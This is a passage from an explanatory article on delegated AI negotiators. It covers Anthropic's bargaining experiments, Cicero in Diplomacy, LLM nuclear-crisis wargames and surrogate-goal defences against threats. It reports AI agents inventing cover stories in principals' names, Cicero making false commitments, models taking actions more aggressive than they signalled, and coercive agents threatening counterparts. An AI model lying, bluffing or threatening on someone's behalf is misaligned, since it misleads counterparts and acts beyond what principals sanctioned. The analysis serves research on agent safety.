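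Ruthless agents therefore did slightly better, which is compatible with Project Deal's inconclusive results. But they may have done so without putting any pressure on the other side. *AI帮你讨价还价？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that some of the cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that their principals liked less, so that every agent could bring a book home. If half of the agents sometimes make such sacrifices, the other half will do better just by not making them. The 0.02 difference therefore doesn't show whether ruthless agents held out longer or lied more.

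A tough agent also has few ways to press for better terms when swapping books. It can't push a price down by another $10 and can only ask for a different book. A ruthless agent might gain more than 0.02 when bargaining over a salary.

### Fighting for the wrong book

Project Swap's agents each ranked ten books, and they put 61% of pairs in the same order as their principals did, compared with about 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good after such a short conversation. But it also found that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their principals, rather than because they traded badly.

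Poor information limits what tough bargaining can achieve. Suppose an agent holds out for one book over another because it believes its principal prefers that book, and it is right 61% of the time. If the principal loses as much when the agent is wrong as they gain when it is right, holding out is worth 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22 of what it would be worth if the agent were always right. The true figure is probably higher, because agents are more likely to misjudge pairs of books that the principal likes about equally, and those mistakes matter less.

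The bicycle seller from the first section faces the same problem with money. Suppose her agent always settles on a price halfway between the buyer's limit, which is $220 for the student, and what the agent believes is her limit.

| The agent believes her limit is | Price paid by the student | Her real gain | Result with a buyer who would pay at most $110 | Result with a buyer who would pay at most $140 |
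|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | $155 | $35 | Sale at $100, a loss of $20 | Sale at $115, a loss of $5 |
| $120 (correct) | $170 | $50 | No sale | Sale at $130, a gain of $10 |
| $150 | $185 | $65 | No sale | No sale |

Two agents using the same strategy would look like a soft bargainer and a tough one in a transcript if the first believed the seller's limit was $90 and the second believed it was $150. Overestimating her limit gets her a higher price from the student, as a binding minimum price would, but it loses her the sale to the buyer who would pay $140.

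Delegation also complicates the idea of a concession. A seller's agent may add the child seat to the deal for nothing because it thinks she has no use for it. If she was keeping the seat for a grandchild, she has made a concession that neither she nor her agent intended. The cooperative book traders, by contrast, knew they were giving something up.

Agents can also say false things in their principals' names. During a long exchange in Project Deal about spending a day with a colleague's dog, one agent apologised for a delay and made up the excuse that it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The story wasn't meant to get better terms, so it wasn't a bluff, but the principal couldn't step in to correct it.

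### Losses that principals don't notice

Participants in Project Deal rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku agents. Some complaints could cancel out in these averages. If the ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, a Haiku user who thought they had received too little for what they sold and paid too much for what they bought would still give an average rating of about 4.

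Participants rated their satisfaction with Opus deals only 0.22 points higher than with Haiku deals on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant. Even if 65% of all such users preferred what Opus got them, a test of this size would fail to detect it about two times in three. The result therefore suggests that the disadvantage wasn't obvious, but it doesn't show that people couldn't perceive it at all.

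These participants could compare the results of four markets, which ordinary principals cannot do. Someone whose agent sells a bicycle for $38 in an ordinary market never finds out that another agent would have got $65. Unlike someone who bargains in person, the seller also never sees the buyer hesitate or feels tempted to hold out a little longer.

Even a few direct comparisons wouldn't reliably show a principal which model got better prices. Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, with Opus representing the seller in one and Haiku in the other, and Opus got $3.64 more on average. The published *p*-value of 0.011 implies that this gap had a standard deviation of about $9 across items. If the gaps followed a bell curve, Haiku would have got the better price for about a third of the items. A principal would need to see roughly 50 items sold by both models to have a good chance of detecting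 the difference.

Forty-six percent of participants said they would pay for a service like this. Customers who can't tell a good agent from a poor one may not know when they are at a disadvantage, and may put little pressure on providers to improve their agents. Michelle Vaccaro, who helped run the MIT competition, told the *Financial Times* that strong models could give bargaining skills to people who could never afford a representative. But according to Colliander, she also warned that gaps in bargaining power could grow if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

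### Rules for an agent with a client

Clients of human representatives can't always judge the service they get either, and the law gives them some protection. Colliander reports that Project Swap's researchers pointed to American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for their clients, and to the licensing exams that brokers and advisers must pass. The researchers suggested that AI agents may need a similar certificate and a test of whether an agent has understood its client.

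Such a test could resemble the comparison of book rankings. A duty to seek the best price could also help with losses that clients don't notice, because an auditor can compare thousands of trades while a client sees only a few.

Neither rule says how an agent should treat the other side. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had been asking law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while still respecting a fair outcome. The company wanted to apply this to agents that haggle over goods, settle disputes with customer service or negotiate salaries. The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic was reportedly considering three questions:

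- whether the user should sign a document setting out the agent's task and the rules it must follow
- how often an agent should check with its principal during a negotiation
- how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming paranoid

Checking in more often would have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard. But it can weaken an agent's position, because an agent that can ask for permission to pay more can't credibly say that its limit is fixed. A signed document would strengthen the agent's position only if it met Schelling's conditions for commitment through a delegate. A document that limited the agent to discussing the price could also give some protection against threats.

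How suspicious an agent should be depends on what it can check. An agent that distrusted every claim would dismiss honest ones too, and might lose a deal both sides wanted.

When an agent is fair to the other side, its principal gets a worse deal. In Project Swap, principals whose agents were told to look after everyone did only slightly worse. Many people would probably accept that in a swap among colleagues, but they might feel differently about their salary. This is a reason to let principals decide in their instructions how generous an agent should be, instead of leaving it to the model's default behavior.

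The instructions would also have to cover threats. In a dispute with a phone company, an agent might say that its principal will cancel the contract unless the company refunds a charge. That is a warning if the principal would cancel, and a lawyer might well send it. But an agent that says its principal will flood the company with false complaints is making a threat in the name of someone who may never have considered doing that.

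## Threats in Diplomacy and simulated nuclear crises

An agent that can flood a phone company with false complaints can do harm in a way that agents in the bargaining tests could not. Researchers have mostly used war games to study such agents, first the board game Diplomacy and later simulated crises between nuclear-armed states.

### Private talks and secret orders

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War and fight over regions called supply centres. Before each round of moves, the players talk in private. Then they write down their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. An army can rarely take a defended region without support from another army, so players need allies. However, the rules don't require players to keep their promises.

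Suppose Austria tells Italy that it will answer any attack by sending every army against Italy, even if Russia then overruns the rest of Austria. This is a threat, because Austria would do better to defend both borders. If Austria says only that it will defend Trieste, that is a warning. Since all orders take effect together, Austria can't retaliate until the round after the attack, and Italy has to guess whether Austria will still be willing to ruin itself by then.

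ANAC added a Diplomacy league in 2017. *Agent Madoff* (2019), which describes one of the entrants, explains that the agents had to search a very large space of possible deals. They struggled to gain anything from negotiating and did not clearly outperform a program that played without it. An agent such as HardHeaded could look up what each deal was worth to it, but in Diplomacy the value of a deal with one neighbour depends on what five other players do next. The league's agents also exchanged formal proposals about moves, so they could not make threats in words.

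In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, a Diplomacy-playing program that could talk to people in ordinary English. A planning program worked out moves for Cicero and its partners, and a language model wrote messages to match. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports that in an online league, Cicero scored over twice the average of the human players and ranked in the top 10% of those who played several games.

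It is less clear how much of this success came from the messages. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive AI systems, examined Cicero's game records and found many deceptions that Meta's paper had not reported. Playing France in one game, Cicero made a commitment it never intended to keep and finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. It also broke an agreement by attacking Russia. In another conversation, it excused an absence by implying that it was a person with a girlfriend.

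A broken promise is weak evidence of a bluff, because Cicero made a new plan every round and may have meant the promise at the time. The commitment it never intended to keep is better evidence. But a few striking lies don't show that Cicero won by lying. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, people played about two dozen games with Cicero and marked the messages they thought were deceptive. The paper concluded that Cicero won through its moves and was not very good at persuading or deceiving people. Players can't mark a lie that fools them completely, so this method may miss some of Cicero's most effective lies. The best-known examples from either analysis are false promises and cover stories, not threats.

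Cicero depended on a planner built for Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduced software that lets ordinary language models play the full game, including the negotiations, without special training. Larger models did best, but smaller ones played adequately. The paper also includes case studies of persuasion and aggressive play.

Other recent tests excluded negotiation. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) checked models' basic skill with passive neutral powers on the board. *DipLLM* (2025) trained a language model for the silent version of Diplomacy and had it play against six copies of an opponent at a time. It won 22.3% of its games, while a player no better than the rest would win at most one in seven, or about 14%. An agent can therefore do well through good moves alone, which makes it hard to tell from a win whether threats or promises helped.

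### From board games to nuclear crises

Crisis simulations have fewer players and a short list of actions, so researchers can more easily see what follows a threat. In an influential early simulation, Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues had language models govern invented nations and choose diplomatic and military actions (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024).

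Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), a policy brief on the study, reports that all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and that some used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive and erratic model was the only one without training on human feedback. The comparison can't isolate the effect of that training because only one model lacked it, and the models are now several generations old.

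*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models and recorded separately what each one announced and what it did. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads to State Beta's 347, but Beta has much larger conventional forces. Each turn goes as follows:

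1. Each model assesses the situation, including how far it can believe the opponent.
2. It predicts the opponent's next action.
3. It issues a signal, which states what it is about to do, and a conditional statement of how it will respond to the other side.
4. It privately chooses an action, which need not match the signal.
5. The game reveals both actions and moves territory towards the side that acted more aggressively, by an amount that depends on the gap between them.

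The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a number, which the models couldn't see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Formal protests were worth 3, a full-scale conventional assault 80, and a nuclear strike on a military target 450. A game ended early if one side got far enough ahead. Nine games had a limit of 40 turns and no other deadline, while twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns built into the story.

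### Saying one thing and doing another

Payne counted a signal as honest if the action was within 50 points of it.

| Model | Action matched signal | Action more aggressive | Action less aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

The last column is the closest to a measure of empty threats, although many of the signals were not threats. Gemini did less than it had announced about a quarter of the time. Claude more often went further than it had announced, especially at high levels of conflict. It matched its signals 84% of the time when acting at a low level, but went beyond them 70% of the time between 200 and 500 points. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust while little is at stake and exploiting it later.

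The scale may explain part of this contrast. The conventional actions are close together, so a state that announces military exercises (40) and then launches a full-scale assault (80) counts as having kept its word under the 50-point rule. Most nuclear actions are at least 100 points apart, so going one step further than announced usually counts as deception.

These signals also probably arrive too late to mislead the other side about that turn. The paper isn't entirely consistent, but according to its detailed description of a turn, neither side sees the other's signal before choosing an action. A false signal could then affect only the sender's reputation. The bicycle seller's invented neighbour is different because the student hears about him before making an offer.

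An accident rule further complicates the record. When a state took an action at the nuclear level, which starts with announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps more aggressive. Only the state that had the accident knew about it. Accidents occurred 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent that an escalation was unintended.

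In one game, GPT-5.2 repeatedly signalled more severe actions than it took, then destroyed Gemini near the deadline. Payne describes this as exploiting a reputation for restraint, and lists the signal as 725 and the action as 1,000. But GPT-5.2 had chosen 725, a campaign of several nuclear strikes, as it had signalled, and the accident rule raised the action to 1,000. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had failed to carry out earlier announcements.

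### What the threats achieved

Payne found 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". GPT-5.2 made 241 of them and Claude 34. The opponent de-escalated on the next turn in 77 cases (27%). The rate was similar for Claude's threats (29%) and GPT-5.2's (27%), although GPT-5.2 failed to follow through on its threats much more often.

These figures can't establish Payne's conclusion that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. They group opponents that escalated with opponents that carried on as before. They also count some successful threats as failures. In one game, Claude warned Gemini that any nuclear launch against its territory would bring an overwhelming response. If Gemini had kept its tanks moving but launched nothing, the threat would have worked, but it would have been counted as a failure because Gemini didn't de-escalate.

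There is also no comparison with turns on which nobody made a threat. If opponents de-escalate on 15% of those turns, the 27% figure suggests that threats help, but if they do so on 40%, it suggests that threats make matters worse.

Nuclear strikes rarely made opponents back down either. Payne's main text says opponents de-escalated after 18% of strikes, but an appendix gives 14% (4 of 28). A strike could still benefit the side that launched it, because the more aggressive side gained territory however the opponent responded.

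That rule affects what counts as a threat. A state in Payne's game can gain territory by striking even if its demand has failed, unlike the bicycle seller with her review. Many of the state's "threats" are therefore closer to warnings by the definitions used here, since it had a reason to attack anyway.

Crises did not reliably calm down when the players believed each other. When Claude played itself, both players rated each other as highly credible, and the game reached nuclear use by turn 4 and a decisive result by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but neither went beyond talking about nuclear weapons in 40 turns. The two pairs had come to believe different things about each other. GPT-5.2's record made its restraint believable, and the other models took advantage of that restraint in games without a deadline.

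### Nobody backed down

Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose a concession in any game. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

Payne finds this alarming, and suggests that training may have taught models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they think any concession would ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation is that Payne designed the game so that one side's gain was the other's loss. The bicycle seller can lower her price and still be glad of the sale, but a state that withdrew 50 kilometres in this game got nothing in return and moved closer to defeat, so even a peaceful player was nearly always better off doing nothing than conceding.

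Pressure can also prevent an agreement that both sides want. In a scheduling negotiation in *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), agents told to coerce got their preferred slot in 53.5% of runs, but up to 44.7% ended with no meeting.

GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Including its game against itself, it used nuclear weapons in one of six open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline. A player that was losing on the final turn could only escalate or accept defeat, whereas a bargainer near a deadline can still make a last offer.

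### How much of this was the scenario?

Payne did not test the same stories with and without deadlines, and acknowledges that the effect of deadlines can't be fully separated from that of the rest of the plot. Some of the plots strongly encouraged escalation. In one, the instructions stated that the side that struck first would probably survive, and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they told a leader facing overthrow that "all options must be considered".

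But these passages can't explain every nuclear strike. A third story, which contained no hint about nuclear weapons, was about mining permits that expired after 15 turns, with everything going to whoever held more territory. On the last turn, GPT-5.2 was behind Claude, reasoned that the alternative was certain defeat, and won by launching a limited nuclear strike. This is decent evidence that a winner-takes-all deadline can be enough to prompt one.

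In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that AI players escalate because of the goals they are given. The two researchers, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, ran a wargame in which AI players could write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. Two nuclear powers with a border dispute found ways out of the crisis, even after one of them was given more tactical weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were used.

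League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and say they can't tell whether goals or free-form moves caused their results to differ from Payne's. They propose a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, varying both. Until somebody does this, Payne's results are better evidence of what models do when told to win a contest than of what they do when left to set their own aims.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers another explanation. Language models learned about nuclear crises from writers such as Schelling, who had much more to say about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private. A model trained on published text would therefore get a distorted picture of nuclear crises. The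 two explanations are compatible, since the goal may give a model a reason to escalate and the training text may show it how.

### Playing a part

Each model also had a character to play. Beta's leader was "unpredictable", "cunning" and "dramatic", with a style described as "intuitive with bravado". Gemini emphasized its own unpredictability in its private notes, and Payne calls it "The Madman". But in one of those notes it copied the phrase "intuitive with bravado" from its instructions. Payne also illustrates Gemini's approach with a remark that, according to the footnote, came from Claude playing Beta.

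Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own distinctive style in each role. If Cold War history had been guiding them, he argues, they would all have behaved like the cautious leaders of that time. This is a good argument that the models differ from one another, but it doesn't show that the roles had no effect, since a model can keep a recognisable style and still act differently in each role.

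A much larger test provides direct evidence that roles matter. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise real countries in 76 crisis scenarios and in others about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States in otherwise identical situations. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies. A quarter of the answers for China that the researchers examined closely mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

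### Twenty-one games

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding. Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 that had no deadline and lost all three that had one, and a few different choices could have changed that record.

Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers, asking each question five times. Their results look far less alarming. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers about crises, though nuclear threats made up 8% to 22%. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike increased the share of nuclear answers by at most 8 percentage points. The increase for GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, was about 4 points.

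In Payne's study, by contrast, at least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Much of the gap comes from counting games instead of choices. An average game contained about 31 choices, two per turn. If each had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one. A 9% chance would raise that to 95%. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that even the most aggressive model took such actions at most 11% of the time, including accidents. It also notes that the accident rule could only escalate, and that it caused two of the three full-scale nuclear wars. Gemini deliberately chose the third.

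The rest of the gap probably comes from having an opponent. Jensen's models answered one question at a time, and no opponent struck back or gained ground. Their answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The outcome of a single game can therefore depend on a choice that the same model might not make again.

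A menu can also leave out milder choices that models would make. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models picked it in 19% of answers about crises and proposed an alternative. On arms control, they did so in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing conditional cooperation. A negotiator would want to see such offers, but Payne's list of actions did not include them.

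### Deaths that nobody believes in

Models may also detect that the crises are simulated, since Payne's states are fictional and he calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. A model that detects this might sensibly maximise its territory and ignore imaginary casualties. Its choices would then be poor evidence of what it would do with a real weapon or a real person's reputation.

GPT-5.2's statement that its strikes should be "strictly limited to military targets" counts somewhat against this, because sparing civilians earned it no territory. The model may have treated the people in the story as if they mattered, or it may have been writing what a responsible president would say. Human players in wargames also know that the war is not real, and Payne's tournament had no human players for comparison.

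Models may also repeat familiar stories instead of responding to the game. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation on the board. A model that follows a known plot in this way could threaten nuclear war because leaders in such stories usually do. Disputes over a bicycle or a phone bill have no famous plot to follow, so a model's behavior in a Cold War simulation may not predict how it would threaten a customer.

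## Surrogate goals as a defence against threats to a delegated agent

Anyone who delegates to an agent that others may threaten has to decide how it should respond. It can give in when the threatened harm is bad enough, or it can refuse every time. Both policies can harm the principal. Over the past ten years, a few researchers have developed another defence, which leaves the agent as willing to give in as before but redirects threats towards something the principal doesn't care about.

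### Why neither giving in nor refusing is safe

The case for a new defence rests on three premises:

1. If an agent gives in to credible threats, other people have a reason to threaten it.
2. If its principal binds it never to give in, some people will threaten it anyway and carry out their threats.
3. If both sides can bind themselves, each has a reason to do so before the other, and their commitments may clash.

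There is some evidence that pressuring a language-model agent works. In the scheduling test by Smith and colleagues, coercive agents got the slot they wanted about half the time, while agents told to negotiate fairly got it in only 2.7% of runs. The coercive agents could also argue their case, so threats may not explain the whole difference. A threatener has to know which agents give in, and may be able to learn this even if most principals keep their instructions private. Thousands of people may use the same model, so someone who finds that one agent gives in can try the same threat on the others.

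The second premise can hold even when the target never gives in, because the threatener may doubt this policy, may not have checked it, or may want to keep a reputation with other targets. If the threatener knows the policy, believes it and hasn't yet committed to anything, threatening is pointless and there should be no threats to carry out. In the scheduling test, the talks that broke down under coercion mostly involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target. It tended to offer a compromise slot instead of conceding, the other agent often held out, and neither side got a meeting.

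An agent that refuses all threats must be able to tell a threat from a warning. If the bicycle seller mentions a real offer from a neighbour, and the agent treats this as a threat and refuses to pay more, its principal loses a bicycle he wanted.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes how commitments can clash. CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems. Suppose two such systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of something they both want, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has done the same.

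One remedy is for each system to demand 60% unless the other has made an incompatible commitment. But a system that backs down in that case gives the other a reason to make a high demand, so each may prefer a commitment with no exceptions.

Being able to read the other side's program doesn't remove the problem, as DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show with two AI assistants arranging a meeting. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Otherwise they get the following:

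| Slot | First principal | Second principal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

An assistant that accepts the other's preferred slot gets 1. One that insists on its own preferred slot gets 3 if the other gives way and 0 if it doesn't, so insisting is better on average if the other has more than a one-in-three chance of giving way. If both assistants estimate the chance to be that high, both insist and the meeting doesn't happen.

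Refusing may still be a good policy in some settings, but these arguments suggest that people will carry out some threats whatever policy the agent follows. A principal would therefore benefit from making those threats less harmful.

### Threatening to burn money

Caspar Oesterheld proposed this defence in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. The name "surrogate goals" comes from Tobias Baumann's 2017 essay *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which suggested giving an agent an additional, "meaningless" goal to draw threats away from its original goals. If threats target the surrogate goal instead, carrying them out does no real damage.

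In the bicycle example, posting a damaging review costs the seller $10 and the student $40. Suppose the student's agent gives in to four such threats out of five and pays $15 extra each time. It refuses the fifth, and the seller posts the review. Leaving aside what happens to the sale after a refusal, the student loses an average of 0.8 × $15 = $12 per threat in higher prices and 0.2 × $40 = $8 from bad reviews. The seller gains an average of $12 per threat and loses 0.2 × $10 = $2.

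The student now instructs the agent to act as if the seller burning $10 of her own money were exactly as bad as the review. The seller can threaten to burn $10 instead. Burning the money costs her as much as posting the review, and the agent gives in just as often. When the agent refuses, she burns the money and the student loses nothing.

| The seller threatens to | Student's average loss from higher prices | Student's average loss from refused threats | Seller's average gain |
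|---|---|---|---|
| post the review | $12 | $8 | $10 |
| burn $10 | $12 | $0 | $10 |

The student still pays as much in extortion as before. Refusing every threat would avoid those payments but cost him $40 whenever the seller carried out a threat. If she carried out threats in fewer than 30% of the cases in which she would otherwise have threatened him, refusing would cost him less than $12 on average and be the better policy. If refusal deterred her less, so that she carried out threats in more than 30% of those cases, a surrogate goal would be better.

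The scheme leaves the seller's position unchanged, so she has no reason to resist it, whereas a successful commitment to refuse would take $10 away from her. The student also doesn't need to work out how strong her position is, as he would if he wanted to pay her a fixed sum to leave him alone.

### Improvements that don't depend on who would have won

In 2022, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised the idea mathematically as a *safe* Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A change to the way delegates play a game is a safe Pareto improvement if this holds however the delegates would otherwise have played. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two countries about to fight over a territory could instruct their delegates to hold a lottery instead, in which each country's chance of winning equals its chance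 of winning the war. The lottery spares both sides the fighting without requiring them to agree on a fair border.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show in detail how such an agreement can work, using a version of the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. If each is sure that the other will swerve, neither will agree to settle the matter with a coin toss. But both can accept the following change:

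| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so whichever choice was better before is still better, and the drivers can expect each other to choose as they would have anyway. No outcome is worse for either driver, and a driver who was certain of getting 5 still gets 5.

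The extra value comes from the second driver's option to concede outright, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. He would never do this on his own, because swerving is always better for him, but the total of 8 is more than the drivers can get in any other way. So they each write "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper and reveal the slips together. Unless both wrote "dare", the second driver concedes and the first pays him 3, 4 or 5, depending on what they wrote. If both wrote "dare", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance that both really dare and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve.

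Sauerberg and Oesterheld also prove that if players can trade with an outside party whose payments depend on the slips, safe improvements exist in nearly every game that isn't constant-sum. In a constant-sum game, such as the contest for territory in Payne's nuclear simulations, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so no change can benefit both.

DiGiovanni summarises a gap in the case for these schemes that Oesterheld himself has pointed out. A safe improvement may leave everyone better off than their default behaviour would, but a party could still do better with some other strategy. The student, for instance, might prefer to commit to refusing, provided the seller learns of the commitment in time.

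### What the threatener has to believe

For a surrogate goal to work, the threatener must know about it, understand it and believe that the agent really has it. A seller who has never heard of surrogate goals will still threaten to post the review. A seller who suspects that the student announced the scheme and then secretly told his agent to ignore burning money will do the same. The student has a motive to do this, since burned money doesn't hurt him.

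The agent must therefore refuse both kinds of threat equally often. Suppose it refuses half of all threats to burn money but still only a fifth of threats to post the review. The seller then gains an average of 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 10 = $2.50 by threatening to burn money and $10 by threatening to post the review, so she goes back to threatening to post the review.

If the agent cares exactly as much about burned money as about the review, the seller has no reason to prefer either threat. The student can give her a reason to threaten to burn money by having the agent refuse only 19% of those threats. This raises her average gain from each one to $10.25 and costs him an extra 15 cents per threat. Alternatively, the agent could become less willing to give in to threats about the review, but this would hurt the student if the seller ignored the scheme and posted the review.

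Choosing the right surrogate is harder when the student doesn't know how much the seller would lose by carrying out the real threat. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists private information as one of two key obstacles. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this mathematically, assuming that only the threatener knows how much it would lose by carrying out each threat, for example through damage to its reputation or the reactions of third parties.

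The bicycle figures show what can go wrong in both directions. The table assumes that the agent still gives in to four out of five threats, and that the seller carries out the remaining one however much she loses by doing so.

| True cost to the seller of posting the review | Her average gain from threatening the review | Her average gain from threatening to burn $10 |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | $11.20 | $10 |
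| $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $25 | $7 | $10 |
| $75 | −$3 | $10 |

If posting the review costs the seller little, she keeps threatening to post it and the surrogate goal achieves nothing. If posting would probably get her banned from the marketplace, at a cost of $75, she would have left the student alone without the surrogate goal, but now she has a cheap and safe way to extort an average of $12. Raising the amount she has to burn would prevent this, but would also lead more sellers with low posting costs to threaten the review again.

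According to DiGiovanni, surrogate goals arguably work only if the principal adopts them before making any other commitments about bargaining. Otherwise, a principal who knows that threats carried out after a refusal will be harmless may give the agent tougher instructions. The other side will expect this and may not cooperate with the scheme. If the principal adopts the surrogate goal first, the agent can decide how hard to bargain while it has something to lose from the threats.

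### A fallback for agents that have already clashed

A surrogate goal helps the target of a threat. DiGiovanni and colleagues extend safe Pareto improvements to cases like the meeting, where both sides make demands. They also assume that each side has beliefs about what the other will do and tries to maximise its expected utility, whereas Oesterheld and Conitzer's model didn't require the parties to assign probabilities to how their delegates would play.

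Each side submits a "renegotiation program" with an ordinary bargaining strategy inside it. The program works as follows:

1. It reads the other side's program and checks whether that is a renegotiation program too. If not, it follows its ordinary strategy.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both followed their ordinary strategies.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement on it, they carry out the improvement. Otherwise they follow their ordinary strategies.

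In the meeting example, both programs could replace any clash with slot 3, which gives each principal 1 instead of 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each side will prefer some renegotiation program to none if it expects the other not to punish its willingness to renegotiate, and if it chooses to renegotiate when otherwise indifferent. Under similar assumptions, each side is guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it could get from any efficient deal, meaning one that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. The efficient deals here are slots 1 and 2, so each principal is guaranteed at least 1, the same payoff as giving in. The researchers also prove that no higher guarantee is possible in general.

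A fallback can also make agents more stubborn. Without one, an assistant that insists on its favourite slot risks getting 0. With slot 3 as the fallback, an assistant gets 3 or 1 if it insists and 1 if it gives in, so both may as well insist. They would then always meet at slot 3 and get 2 between them, which is better than not meeting but worse than the 4 they would get between them from slot 1 or 2.

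The natural solution is to offer the fallback only to agents that don't bargain harder because of it. DiGiovanni acknowledges that one of the 2024 algorithms needs reworking because it makes the offer unconditionally, which invites exploitation. The proofs also assume that both sides submit their programs at the same time and can read each other's code exactly. Companies could come close to meeting these conditions with contracts that run automatically on a blockchain, but an ordinary language-model agent can't, because the other side sees only its messages.

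### Building a surrogate goal into a language model

In April 2026, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues reported what they describe as the first experiments on surrogate goals (*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*). They tested whether a language model would respond to a threat to burn money as it would to a normal threat. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, date from 2023 and 2024.

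The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they then filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its online directory. Each scenario came with three threats that would cost the threatener the same amount:

- a normal threat, such as spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant
- a surrogate threat to burn the threatener's own money
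- a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas

The model had to advise the target whether to give in. The researchers asked it 20 times per scenario to estimate how likely it was to recommend giving in.

Early trials revealed two problems. Some models seemed inclined never to give in to any threat, which would make a surrogate goal trivial to implement. Other models, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as much as to normal ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that this came from the models' training text, since a person in a story who threatens to bake extremely salty bread unless somebody pays $100 probably has a reason to think the threat will work.

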